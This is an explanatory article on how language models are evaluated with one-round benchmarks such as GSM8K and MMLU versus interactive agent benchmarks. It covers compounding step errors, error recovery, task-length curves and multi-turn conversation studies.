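# One-round question answering and interactive agent benchmarks: testing sequential reasoning and planning in language models

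## One-round tests, interactive tests and the terms that describe them

Researchers compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with rules for grading them. In a one-round benchmark, as in a written exam, the model receives a complete question and returns one answer, which a program, another model or a person grades. Most older benchmarks are of this kind. In an interactive benchmark, the model acts inside something that responds, such as a website or a game. Each action changes what the model sees or can do next, and the grade depends on the result of those actions. Interactive benchmarks have become more numerous as developers have turned language models into agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps.

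### GSM8K and MMLU

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a one-round test of about 8,500 grade-school word problems. One problem asks how many cookies each person eats if Beth bakes four batches of two dozen and shares them equally among 16 people. The solution takes three steps (8 dozen, 96 cookies, 6 each). The model reads the problem and writes out a solution, but the grader checks only the final number, so a solution that reaches 6 by bad reasoning scores the same as a sound one.

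Cobbe and colleagues describe GSM8K problems as taking 2 to 8 steps. In *GSM-∞*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) later counted the arithmetic operations in each of the roughly 1,300 test problems and found between 2 and 12, with most problems needing 3 or 4. Only 26 problems need exactly eight. GSM8K therefore tests step-by-step reasoning, but mostly over short sequences.

This was hard for language models in 2021. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, and extrapolated that a model would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80% of the problems. They improved on fine-tuning alone by having the model write 100 solutions to each problem and training a second model to pick the most promising. OpenAI reported that this system solved 55% of a set of problems on which a small sample of 9- to 12-year-olds scored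 60%. The extrapolation did not hold. CodeSOTA, a site that collects reported scores, lists GPT-5 at 99.2% and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 at 99.7%.

A GSM8K score of 99.7% is a little odd because some of the questions are faulty. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review that put the share of invalid questions at about 5%, with faults including ambiguous wording and wrong answer keys. That is about 66 of the 1,319 test questions, yet a model scoring 99.7% misses only four, so it must match the key on nearly all the faulty ones. It may guess the intended reading, or the answers may have been in its training data; the final scores don't show which. Rankings near the top are also fragile. When reviewers revised the questions, DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest to second place.

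MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, tests knowledge more than calculation. For *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) had students gather 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects from free online sources, including practice material for medical licensing exams. The prompt names the subject, gives up to five solved examples, asks the new question and ends with the word "Answer:". In the original set-up, testers compare the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text and take the most probable letter as its answer, so the model does not write a reply.

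Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and its three smaller versions all scored close to chance. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues put expert accuracy at 89.8%, but this figure is less reliable than it looks because they based it on the 95th percentile of real exam-takers and filled the gaps with educated guesses. GPT-3's accuracy also varied widely by subject, with 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry. Given the start of a sentence about the order of operations, it correctly listed parentheses, exponents, multiplication and so on, but it then gave 3 as the answer to (1 + 1) × 2.

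Frontier models now match or beat the human baseline on MMLU, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted a growth curve to the best MMLU score at each date and found it levelling off towards 94%, though the curve rests on seven points and fits only slightly better than a straight line. Some developers have stopped publishing MMLU scores. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without one, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). Scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with ten answer options instead of four, are also nearing the maximum. The 15 best models scored between 87% and 91.2% in early 2026, according to Stanford HAI, and by June Claude Fable 5 had scored 91.5%, according to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026).

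The usual word for this is saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and have no room left to improve. To measure it they take the best score on a leaderboard, $s_1$, and the fifth best, $s_5$, and divide the gap by the standard error of the difference, which is a measure of noise:

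$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

When the differences among the top five models are within the noise, $S$ is near 1. Of the 60 benchmarks they examined, including GSM8K and MMLU, 29 had an $S$ of 0.7 or more. Their noise estimate is generous, though, because by default they replace the number of questions with its square root, so the 12,000 or so questions of MMLU-Pro count as about 110. First and fifth place in Stanford HAI's list for MMLU-Pro are 2.6 points apart. That gap is well within the noise for 110 questions but more than six standard errors for 12,000. A benchmark can therefore count as saturated by this measure and still give some information about which model is better.

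One-round tests became the standard because they are easy to grade by comparing a letter or a number with a key, they are repeatable because every model gets the same questions, and they allow comparison on a far larger scale than anything else in the field. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026), for example, uses data on whether each of 4,272 models got each of 13,232 MMLU questions right. Such data can also be used to find errors in the test. Truong and colleagues looked for questions that weak models answered correctly more often than strong ones, and sent those to experts. On the benchmark where this worked best, 84% of the flagged questions turned out to be flawed.

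MMLU scores are not fully comparable when laboratories use different prompts. According to Stanford HAI, rewording the prompt changes a model's score by 4 to 5 points, which is more than the gap between many leading models.

### The agent loop

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects, and use that feedback to adapt what they do next. It divides an agent built on a language model into the model and the harness, the code around the model that assembles its prompts, keeps its memory, calls its tools and runs the loop. The environment is whatever the agent acts in, such as a website, a game or a program.

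Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table for two at a certain restaurant on Friday, between seven and nine. The harness gives the model the request and the restaurant's booking page, and the model picks an action, such as setting the party size to two. The harness carries out the action in a browser and passes the resulting page back to the model, which picks the next action. This continues until the agent declares the task finished or reaches the step budget, the largest number of actions it may take. The trajectory is the full record of the pages it received and the actions it took.

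Mathematicians describe such a loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action, with no further reference to the past. The parts look like this in the booking task:

| Part | Symbol | In the booking task |
|---|---|---|
| State | $s$ | The restaurant's reservation records, the half-filled form and the page now open |
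| Action | $a$ | Typing in a field, clicking a button, going back |
| Transition probabilities | $T(s' \mid s, a)$ | How likely each new state is after a click, given that other customers are booking too |
| Observation | $o$ | The page that the agent receives |
| Observation probabilities | $O(o \mid s', a)$ | How likely the site is to display a given page, including an out-of-date list of free times |
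| Reward | $R(s, a)$ | 1 if the agent finishes with the right booking in the records, otherwise 0 |
| Horizon | $H$ | The step budget, say 20 actions |

The phrase "partially observable" refers to the gap between the state and the observation. The agent receives a page; the reservation records stay hidden. An ideal agent would therefore hold a belief $b$, a probability for every state the world might be in, and revise it after each observation:

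$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

Suppose the agent starts with a 50% probability that the eight o'clock table is free. The site always lists a table that is free, but because its list lags behind, it also lists a taken table 10% of the time. If the agent presses "search" and eight o'clock appears, the probability that the table is free rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 91%, ignoring the chance that someone books it in those few seconds. If the agent then clicks on eight o'clock and gets a notice that the table has gone, the probability drops to zero and half past eight becomes the better choice. Agents built on language models normally choose the next action from the past pages and actions kept in their input, without running this calculation.

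An optimal strategy is a rule for choosing actions, given everything seen so far, that achieves the highest possible expected total reward, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$. A computer can find the optimal strategy for a toy example like this one, but for a live website the strategy exists only in principle, because nobody can write down the $T$ or $O$ needed to compute it.

In the example, the shortest solution takes six actions: party size, date, search, time, name, confirm. The success rate is the share of attempts that end with the right booking, and step accuracy is the share of individual actions that are correct. The two can differ widely, since an agent that picks the wrong Friday but gets the other five actions right has a step accuracy of 83% but fails to make the right booking.

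A one-round test fits the same scheme with the horizon set to 1. The agent makes one observation (the question), takes one action (the answer) and collects its reward. The answer key is a hidden part of the state, but a well-made question determines it completely, unlike the invalid questions in GSM8K.

### What counts as interaction

Many tests look interactive but are not. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines a test as interactive when the system works in a loop with something outside itself (tools, an environment, users or other agents), what it meets next depends at least partly on what it did before, and that dependence matters for judging the system.

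The middle condition matters most. If a tester writes ten customer messages in advance and sends them one by one, whatever the model replies, the dialogue has ten turns but no interaction. If the tester instead answers the model's questions, so that asking about food allergies reveals one, the dialogue is interactive, even if it has only two turns. Xuan and colleagues also exclude a model's private reasoning, however long, because nothing outside the model responds to it. Tool calls that amount to hidden computation don't count either. For GSM8K, for example, Cobbe and colleagues gave their models a calculator that replaced a model's own arithmetic whenever the model wrote a sum in the right format. The calculator responded to the model, but it returned only results that the question already determined.

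WebArena, in which agents complete tasks on working copies of websites, clearly meets the definition. Mind2Web, in which a model predicts the next action on recorded web pages, is harder to classify. Xuan and colleagues list it among tests of interaction with web pages, but the recorded pages do not change in response to the model's predictions.

The last condition, that the dependence must matter, is looser than the others, and whether a test meets it can vary from model to model. When a test asks an agent to answer a question by searching the web, a model that doesn't know the answer has to rely on the search results. A model that memorised the answer during training can also produce a trajectory of searches and clicks, but it would have given the same answer without them.

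### Long reasoning without interaction

People often call both kinds of test "multi-step", but the term covers two largely unrelated demands. Sequential reasoning means working through many steps, each of which depends on earlier ones, and it needs no environment. Interaction means that new information arrives after an action.

Zhou and colleagues use a program to generate one-round problems that require sequential reasoning of adjustable length. The program draws a random graph in which each node is a quantity, such as the price of an egg, and each link records that one quantity depends on another. It then turns the graph into a word problem in the style of GSM8K. The number of operations on the shortest route to the answer measures how long the chain of reasoning has to be, and it can be set as high as desired. The program can also add decoy quantities that the solution never uses. However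 long the problem gets, the prompt contains everything needed to solve it.

Other tasks require interaction but little reasoning. A model can check whether the restaurant opens on Mondays with one click, but if it has no record of the opening hours, more reasoning will not supply them. Booking the table requires both, since the agent has to find out which times are free and then reason about what it finds.

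Some environments fall between one-round and interactive tests. A sliding-tile puzzle with known rules and every tile in view is interactive by Xuan and colleagues' definition, because each move changes the board. But a perfect planner could write out all its moves in advance. Language models are not perfect planners, so seeing the board after each move can still help them. Cobbe and colleagues observed that a model writing a solution piece by piece had no mechanism for correcting its own errors, so a solution that went off course soon became unrecoverable. If the board plainly looks wrong after a bad move, the agent at least has a chance to notice.

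An agent that fails to book a table may have reasoned badly from the pages it saw, or it may never have opened the page that listed the free times. Both failures count the same in the success rate, so telling them apart requires the trajectory.

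## Why long chains of dependent steps fail

The restaurant booking described earlier takes six correct actions, and one wrong date is enough to spoil it. Suppose that an agent gets each step right with the same probability $p$, that an error on one step makes errors on the others neither more nor less likely, and that any error is fatal. A task of $n$ steps then succeeds with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

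An agent that gets each step right with probability $p = 0.99$ would complete a 50-step task 61% of the time, compared with 8% for an agent with $p = 0.95$. The gap is much smaller over four steps, about the length of a typical GSM8K problem, where the same agents would succeed 96% and 81% of the time.

| Step accuracy | 4 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps | Length at which success drops below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
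| 95% | 81% | 8% | 0.004% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 96% | 61% | 13% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 95% | 82% | 693 steps |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round to get the longest task that an agent can complete with a chosen success rate $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

When the per-step accuracy $p$ is close to 1, the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate is almost inversely proportional to its error rate, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors can handle tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues conclude that scores on short tests can make progress look slower than it is, because going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than a point.

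Agents can also correct themselves. If an agent notices and undoes a share $c$ of its errors, its effective step accuracy is

$$p' = 1 - (1 - p)(1 - c)$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $c = 0.8$, this is $1 - 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.99$. Catching four errors in five therefore raises success on the 50-step task from 8% to 61%, or to 59% if the repeated step can go wrong too. However, the agent has to catch the error while it can still be undone and have enough steps left in its budget to fix it. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone even if the agent notices the mistake.

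### Chains inside a single answer

The formula does not need an environment, so a one-round test can check it. *seqBench* (Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi, 2025) generates mazes with locked doors and describes each one as a list of facts. The model has to write the whole sequence of actions, including picking up keys and unlocking doors, in one answer. The program builds each maze backwards from the goal. It chooses a cell for a key, locks a door somewhere on the path between that cell and the goal, and then repeats the process from the key's cell. This guarantees that the maze has a solution and sets the number of detours. The number of actions in the solution varies, and testers can select mazes by it.

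On 40-by-40 grids with two keys, success fell exponentially with the number of actions $L$, following $e^{-L/L_0}$. This is the compounding formula with $p = e^{-1/L_0}$. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, $L_0$ was 85.7, which implies a step accuracy of 98.8% and a 50% chance of success at about 59 actions. For Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, $L_0$ was 1.6, which implies a step accuracy of 54%. Ramezanali and colleagues saw the same kind of decline in GPT-5, which was released as they were finishing the paper.

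A good fit is to be expected here, because the maze gives no feedback. A model can notice a wrong turn only by catching it in its own reasoning before it answers. Length was not the only factor, however. With solutions of 40 to 60 actions, adding as many irrelevant facts as relevant ones cut Gemini's success rate from over 70% to about 20%. More detours for keys also lowered success, while shuffling the order of the facts made little difference. When the models made errors, they mostly left out necessary steps and seldom invented rooms.

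It is also unclear what should count as a step. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave models pictures of mazes and asked for the shortest path as a list of moves, with no tools allowed. An answer counted only if the model correctly judged whether the goal was reachable, gave the right length and listed a correct shortest path. In the main runs, from March 2026, GPT-5.4 solved 91 of 100 mazes, and in April the newly released GPT-5.5 solved 96. In their written reasoning, the models typically turned the picture into a grid of text and then listed possible paths step by step until one reached the goal. They did this even when instructed not to.

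Every maze in the collection could be solved in 42 moves or fewer, but a model that lists paths has to get many more steps right. GPT-5.5 used about 1,100 to 2,200 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per solved maze, depending on its reasoning setting, and some other models used over 15,000. On ten 20-by-20 mazes, GPT-5.5 hit its token limit and solved four. With reasoning off or at its lowest setting, models solved between 2% and 15% of the mazes. GPT-5.5 without reasoning solved all eight of the nearly empty mazes but only two of the 15 in the next group, so it could read the picture but still fail to find a path.

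Rodríguez Salgado concludes that high scores on mazes do not imply human-like spatial understanding. That seems right, although systematic search is a sound way to find a shortest path, and the answer key also came from a search program. Claude models had trouble at an earlier step, reading the picture. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31% of mazes from pictures and 90% when given the correct grid as text, so most of its failures came before the search began.

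### Carrying out a plan that is already given

An agent can fail a long task because its plan is bad or because it carries out a good plan badly. Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure only how well models carry out a plan, so they supplied the plan. The model first receives a dictionary that pairs each of a set of five-letter words with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn it is given one word and has to look up the number, add it to a running total and report the new total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best model in the main experiment, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its attempts. These models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

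Step accuracy fell as the turns went on, though a constant accuracy of about 95% would give a similar overall result. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model properly added the new number to the total it had last reported, even if that total was wrong.

This could have happened because the transcript was getting longer or because it contained the model's own errors. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with correct ones or with a chosen share of wrong ones, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a clean transcript, the largest models were still nearly perfect. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, in both large and small models, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Because the researchers inserted the errors themselves, differences in difficulty between attempts cannot explain this drop. The result directly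 contradicts the independence assumption, at least for models that answer without reasoning.

Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Dropping older turns from the input also helped, but this works only when the latest total is the only information required.

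The experimenters then gave each model many words at once and searched for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Among these 2025 models, GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the formula held, GPT-5's result would imply a step accuracy of 99.99%. However, numbers can be added in any order, so the steps depend on each other less strictly than those in a maze.

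Even reasoning models do not have a fixed step accuracy. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, chains of small calculations in which each result feeds into the next. Some chains had 24 steps and others had 48, and the first 24 steps were identical. The model got all of those first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. The result held up in three more experiments, one with a different model. Most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. So $p$ depends on $n$, and multiplying step accuracies measured on short tasks will overestimate success on long ones, at least for these two fairly small models.

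### How often agents recover

Recovery is harder to measure because someone has to find the mistakes in the trajectories. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 trajectories from software engineering, work in a computer terminal and biological data analysis. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each. A step counted as a mistake only if it was wrong given the evidence available at the time and took the agent off any path to a solution. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake.

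Rahman and colleagues also found that a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Self-conditioning or something like it probably explains some of this, but the ratio also rises when some runs are harder than others, because the hard runs contain most of the errors. Software agents often failed to notice their mistakes but recovered anyway because their environment gave them plenty of feedback, whereas computer-use agents were more likely to notice their mistakes and then get stuck.

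*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports lower noticing rates for computer-use agents working across several applications. Without a hint, the six models noticed between 19.8% and 37.7% of their mistakes. High-level mistakes, such as a wrong decision about what to do next, went unnoticed for a median of 17 steps, and 60% of them surfaced only at the last step. With these rates in place of the 80% above, the recovery formula gives an agent with $p = 0.95$ a 13% to 21% chance of completing a 50-step task, even if it undoes every mistake it notices. That estimate is probably too low, because the noticing rates come from failed runs and leave out mistakes that agents caught in successful runs.

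Attempts to fix a mistake can also fail. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when GPT-4 edited code in SWE-agent, a harness for fixing software, it eventually made a successful edit 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one edit had failed.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) found that long tasks were easier than $p^n$ implies, while the evidence so far suggests they are harder. Its agents carry out office-style workflows by sending requests to simulated business software, and the same subtasks appear both on their own and in chains of up to 20. Across 19 models, agents passed 93% of single subtasks and 61% of 20-subtask chains, or 74% after leaving out chains that no model passed. The observed pass rate was 33 points higher than the product of the subtask rates.

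Part of the reason is that a chain of 20 subtasks has fewer than 20 steps at which a mistake fails the run. The grader checks the final answer, the final state of the software, and any earlier subtasks that later ones depend on, and there are few such dependencies. Successful runs on these chains took a median of 14 requests, fewer than one per subtask. Failures were also concentrated at the end of the chain. In 77% of failed runs, again excluding chains that no agent passed, the agent got the software into the correct final state but then failed to deliver the answer properly. The formula can therefore be wrong in either direction, depending partly on how many steps the grader checks.

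### HORIZON: making the same tasks longer

The tasks in most interactive benchmarks differ in length but also in many other ways. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, tried to vary length alone with a benchmark called HORIZON. They define two measures: the shortest solution length, $H^*$, and depth, $s$, which is the largest number of decision points on any route through the task. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes at least eight actions, so $H^* = 8$ even if an agent takes fifty. A plain sequence has $s = 1$, while "if A holds, do B, otherwise do C, then merge the results" has $s = 3$.

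They then lengthen tasks in one of two ways. Depth extension inserts extra steps that even an ideal agent could not skip, for example one or two permission checks in a task on a computer's operating system:

$$H^*_{\text{depth}}(s) = H^*_{\text{base}} + \Delta(s)$$

Breadth extension joins $s$ separate tasks into one, with some overhead $\varepsilon(s)$ for switching between them and checking that a later task has not undone an earlier one:

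$$H^*_{\text{breadth}}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{s} H^*_i + \varepsilon(s)$$

In the results, $s$ simply counts how far a task has been extended.

The tasks come from four domains: websites (from WebArena), operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms that move coloured cubes. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet and collected 3,132 trajectories, of which 36.3% succeeded. Both models date from 2025, and stronger ones have come out since, so we can infer little about current agents from the lengths at which these two broke down.

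If success followed $p^n$, each added subtask would multiply the success rate by the same factor, so the rate would fall steeply at first and then flatten. Wang and colleagues report that success instead held steady or fell gently when tasks were extended slightly, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early on websites and later for operating systems and databases.

The robot arms do not fit that description well, because the biggest drop in success came with the first increase in task length. GPT-5-mini's success rate went from 93% on the shortest tasks to 41%, 26% and 7% on successively longer ones, and Claude's went from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%. This domain is also hardly interactive. The model writes a complete plan before the simulator executes it, so it cannot react if a gripper drops a cube. There are also only 135 robot trajectories and 84 database trajectories, compared with 2,146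 for operating systems.

For websites and operating systems, Wang and colleagues kept only tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a baseline run. Some of those successes were presumably lucky, so part of the later drop in performance would have happened even if the tasks had stayed the same length.

To find out why agents failed, a language model read the failed trajectories and sorted them into seven types:

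| Failure type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Something changes or misfires and the agent misses it | A command fails for lack of permission, and the agent carries on as if it had worked |
| Instruction | The agent misses part of the request | Asked to put a block in a bowl of a different colour, it picks the matching bowl |
| False assumption | It treats a guess as a fact | It fills in a contact form with an invented name and email address |
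| Planning error | Steps are missing or in the wrong order | It deletes a backup before the data transfer has finished |
| Catastrophic forgetting | It ignores an earlier instruction that is still in its input | Told to buy only new goods, it later adds a "renewed" item to the cart |
| History error accumulation | It keeps building on an early mistake | It reuses a table that lacks a filter, which inflates every later total |
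| Memory limitation | Earlier information no longer fits in its input | It loses figures that it read near the top of a long list |

Planning errors were the most common type in every domain, from 37% of failures on operating systems to 95% with the robot arms. Among the other types, memory limitations made up 18% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 2% of Claude's, while environment failures were more common for Claude (33%). Wang and colleagues say that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer, but their charts break down failure types by domain and model, not by task length.

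History error accumulation, the type closest to compounding errors, made up only 0.1% of failures on operating systems and did not occur elsewhere. The low count may be due more to the labelling than to the agents' behaviour, since each failure gets one label, for its most immediate cause. The paper's own example could easily have been given another label. An agent on a shopping site found the total of the latest cancelled order, $365.42, but decided to visit the video games page before reporting it. It kept leaving the orders page until it had used all 60 of its allowed steps.

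### Failure rates per minute of work

Steps are awkward to count when tasks have little in common. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, counted minutes instead. He used data from METR, an organisation that measures AI systems by the length of task they can complete, with length defined as the time the task takes a human. Ord found that a constant chance of failure per human-minute explained the data about as well as METR's own curve. Each agent then has a half-life $T$, and its success rate on a task of $t$ minutes is

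$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T}$$

This is $p^n$ with minutes in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks succeeds on a quarter of two-hour tasks. Under this formula, an agent reaches 80% success on tasks about 0.32 times as long as those on which it reaches 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord thought 0.25 was close enough to 0.32 given the noise, and took the fit as a hint that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

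The model did not fit the human results. Humans succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, which under the model would imply a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate there was above 20%.

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) refitted the METR data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change as a task goes on:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

With $k = 1$ the failure rate is constant, and with $k$ below 1 it falls over time. Hamilton got a $k$ of about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. In February, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord withdrew his earlier hypothesis, mainly because $k$ was below 1 for every model.

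This seems odd, because if errors lead to more errors, the failure rate should rise during a task. The explanation may be that the METR data combine tasks of very different difficulty. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half a 10% risk. The average risk starts at 5.5%. After 30 minutes, most attempts at the hard tasks have failed, so nearly all the remaining attempts are at easy ones and the average risk has fallen to about 1.5%, even though no agent has become more reliable. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao has since proved that curves like Hamilton's are compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or even rises within each task. Running the same tasks several times can help test this explanation, because if difficulty varies widely, an agent will succeed repeatedly on some tasks and fail repeatedly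 on others. But reading the result as a failure rate within a task still requires the early part of a long task to be as easy as a short task, and Zhao's experiment with the 24 shared steps contradicts this.

The data may not reflect a chain of steps. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes treating a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess opponent's rating, so that an agent of strength $h$ completes a task of length $t$ with probability $h/(h+t)$. The length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time would then be exactly a quarter of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. This matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet better than the half-life model does, but one noisy ratio is weak evidence.

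The choice of curve matters most for tasks that an agent must almost never fail. Ord points out that the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time is about 20 times shorter on Hamilton's curve than on METR's, and that neither curve fits the data better.

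## Information that only arrives during the task

Whoever writes a complete question, such as a GSM8K problem, has already worked out which facts matter. An agent booking a table must decide for itself what to find out, look or ask in the right place, and change its plan if the answer is unexpected.

A guessing game isolates these skills. Someone picks a whole number from 1 to 1,000 at random. A model that has to name it in one round will be right once in a thousand tries, however capable it is. Now let the model ask $k$ yes-or-no questions first. There are at most $2^k$ possible sequences of answers, and the model can name only one number after each sequence, so its chance of success is at most

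$$P_{\max}(k) = \min\left(1, \frac{2^k}{1000}\right)$$

With five yes/no questions, a player has at most a 3.2% chance of identifying a number chosen at random from 1 to 1,000. Nine questions raise the limit to 51.2%, and ten are enough to be certain, because $2^{10} = 1024$. A player can reach these limits by halving the range each time, starting with "Is it greater than 500?".

Poor questions waste nearly all of this. A player who asks "Is it 1?", "Is it 2?" and so on ten times, then guesses, wins 1.1% of the time. A player who writes down ten "greater than" questions in advance does no better, since ten fixed cut-offs only divide the range into 11 stretches. Each question has to depend on the previous answer. (If the rules also allowed questions about the number's binary digits, ten questions fixed in advance would be enough, so the need to adapt depends on what a player may ask.)

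The player also has to revise its beliefs correctly. Suppose it hears that the number is greater than 500 and greater than 750, and then learns that the second answer was wrong. It should keep the first conclusion and drop the second, which leaves the range from 501 to 750.

### The same tasks, whole and in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when a model gets a familiar one-round task bit by bit. It takes 600 tasks of six kinds from existing benchmarks and splits each into pieces. One of the GSM8K problems asks how long Jay needs to stockpile 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. (He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours.) In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and gives the rate, the target and the melting in later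 messages. GPT-4o-mini plays the user and reveals at most one piece per message, choosing whichever best fits the conversation, until the tested model answers correctly or the pieces run out.

Fifteen models attempted each task ten times in each of three forms: the original, a single message listing all the pieces, and the pieces one message at a time. The single-message form tests whether the rewording alone lowers scores. Models kept about 95% of their original score on it, but only 61% when the pieces came one at a time. The paper reports this as an average drop of 39%, which is relative to the original score, not in percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, fell from 90.2% to 64.3% on GSM8K problems, and from 97.8% to 36.3% on tasks that required it to write commands for other software. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, scores also dropped when a task was split across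 just two messages.

The scoring favours the conversations. In the 2026 version of their paper, Laban and colleagues explain that a model gets credit for its best answer at any point, so it has several attempts when the task comes in pieces and only one when it comes whole.

Laban and colleagues divided the drop into a loss of ability and a loss of reliability. They took the 90th percentile of a model's scores over the ten runs of a task as its aptitude, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles as its unreliability:

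$$A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" reports that when instructions arrived in pieces, aptitude (the 90th percentile of a model's scores over repeated runs) fell by 16% on average, while unreliability (the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles) rose by 112%. It concludes that the models mostly became less reliable rather than less able. However, four of the six kinds of task are pass or fail, scored either 100 or 0. If a model solves such a task in all ten runs when given the full instructions at once, but in only two when given them in pieces, its aptitude stays at 100 while its unreliability jumps from 0 to 100. The results therefore show that models still sometimes succeed on most of the tasks, which is a weaker claim than that their ability is nearly intact.

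In the transcripts, the models tended to propose a full solution before they had the facts, fill the gaps with assumptions, and keep those assumptions when the facts arrived. This may explain why they fail. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better. Their replies were 33% longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

Laban and colleagues also tried ending each conversation with a message that repeated every piece. On four of the six task types, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 76.6%, but the model scored 90.9% when it received only the list of pieces. Since the last message contained everything the model needed, the remaining gap of 14 points must come from the conversation before it. Sinha and colleagues saw something similar with running totals, where models became less accurate when the transcript contained their own earlier mistakes.

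### Whether the simulated user is to blame

In February 2026, Liu, Zhu and colleagues replied in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the experiment's results reflect the simulated users more than the models. The simulated user never objects to a wrong assumption, so a model can reasonably take the next fragment as a sign that its assumption was right. The user is passive by design, and a prompt for this kind of simulator, reproduced in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), describes the user as "inherently lazy" and tells GPT-4o-mini not to be proactive. Many real users would object if a model started calculating with numbers they had never mentioned.

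Liu and colleagues placed a second language model, a mediator, between the user and the model being tested. The mediator reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. Another model derived the mediator's rules by comparing failed conversations with complete versions of the same tasks. One rule is to collect facts only from the user's messages and ignore the tested model's replies. The scores below are averages over four kinds of task.

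| Model | Whole task | In pieces | In pieces, with the request restated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 48.5% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% |

The 92.7% for GPT-5.2 looks like a mistake, because its four task scores average 91.1%. Restating the request recovered a little over half of the loss for each model. Giving GPT-4o-mini a memory system that stored facts about the user raised its score only from 53.6% to 56.5%, so forgetting doesn't seem to be the main problem.

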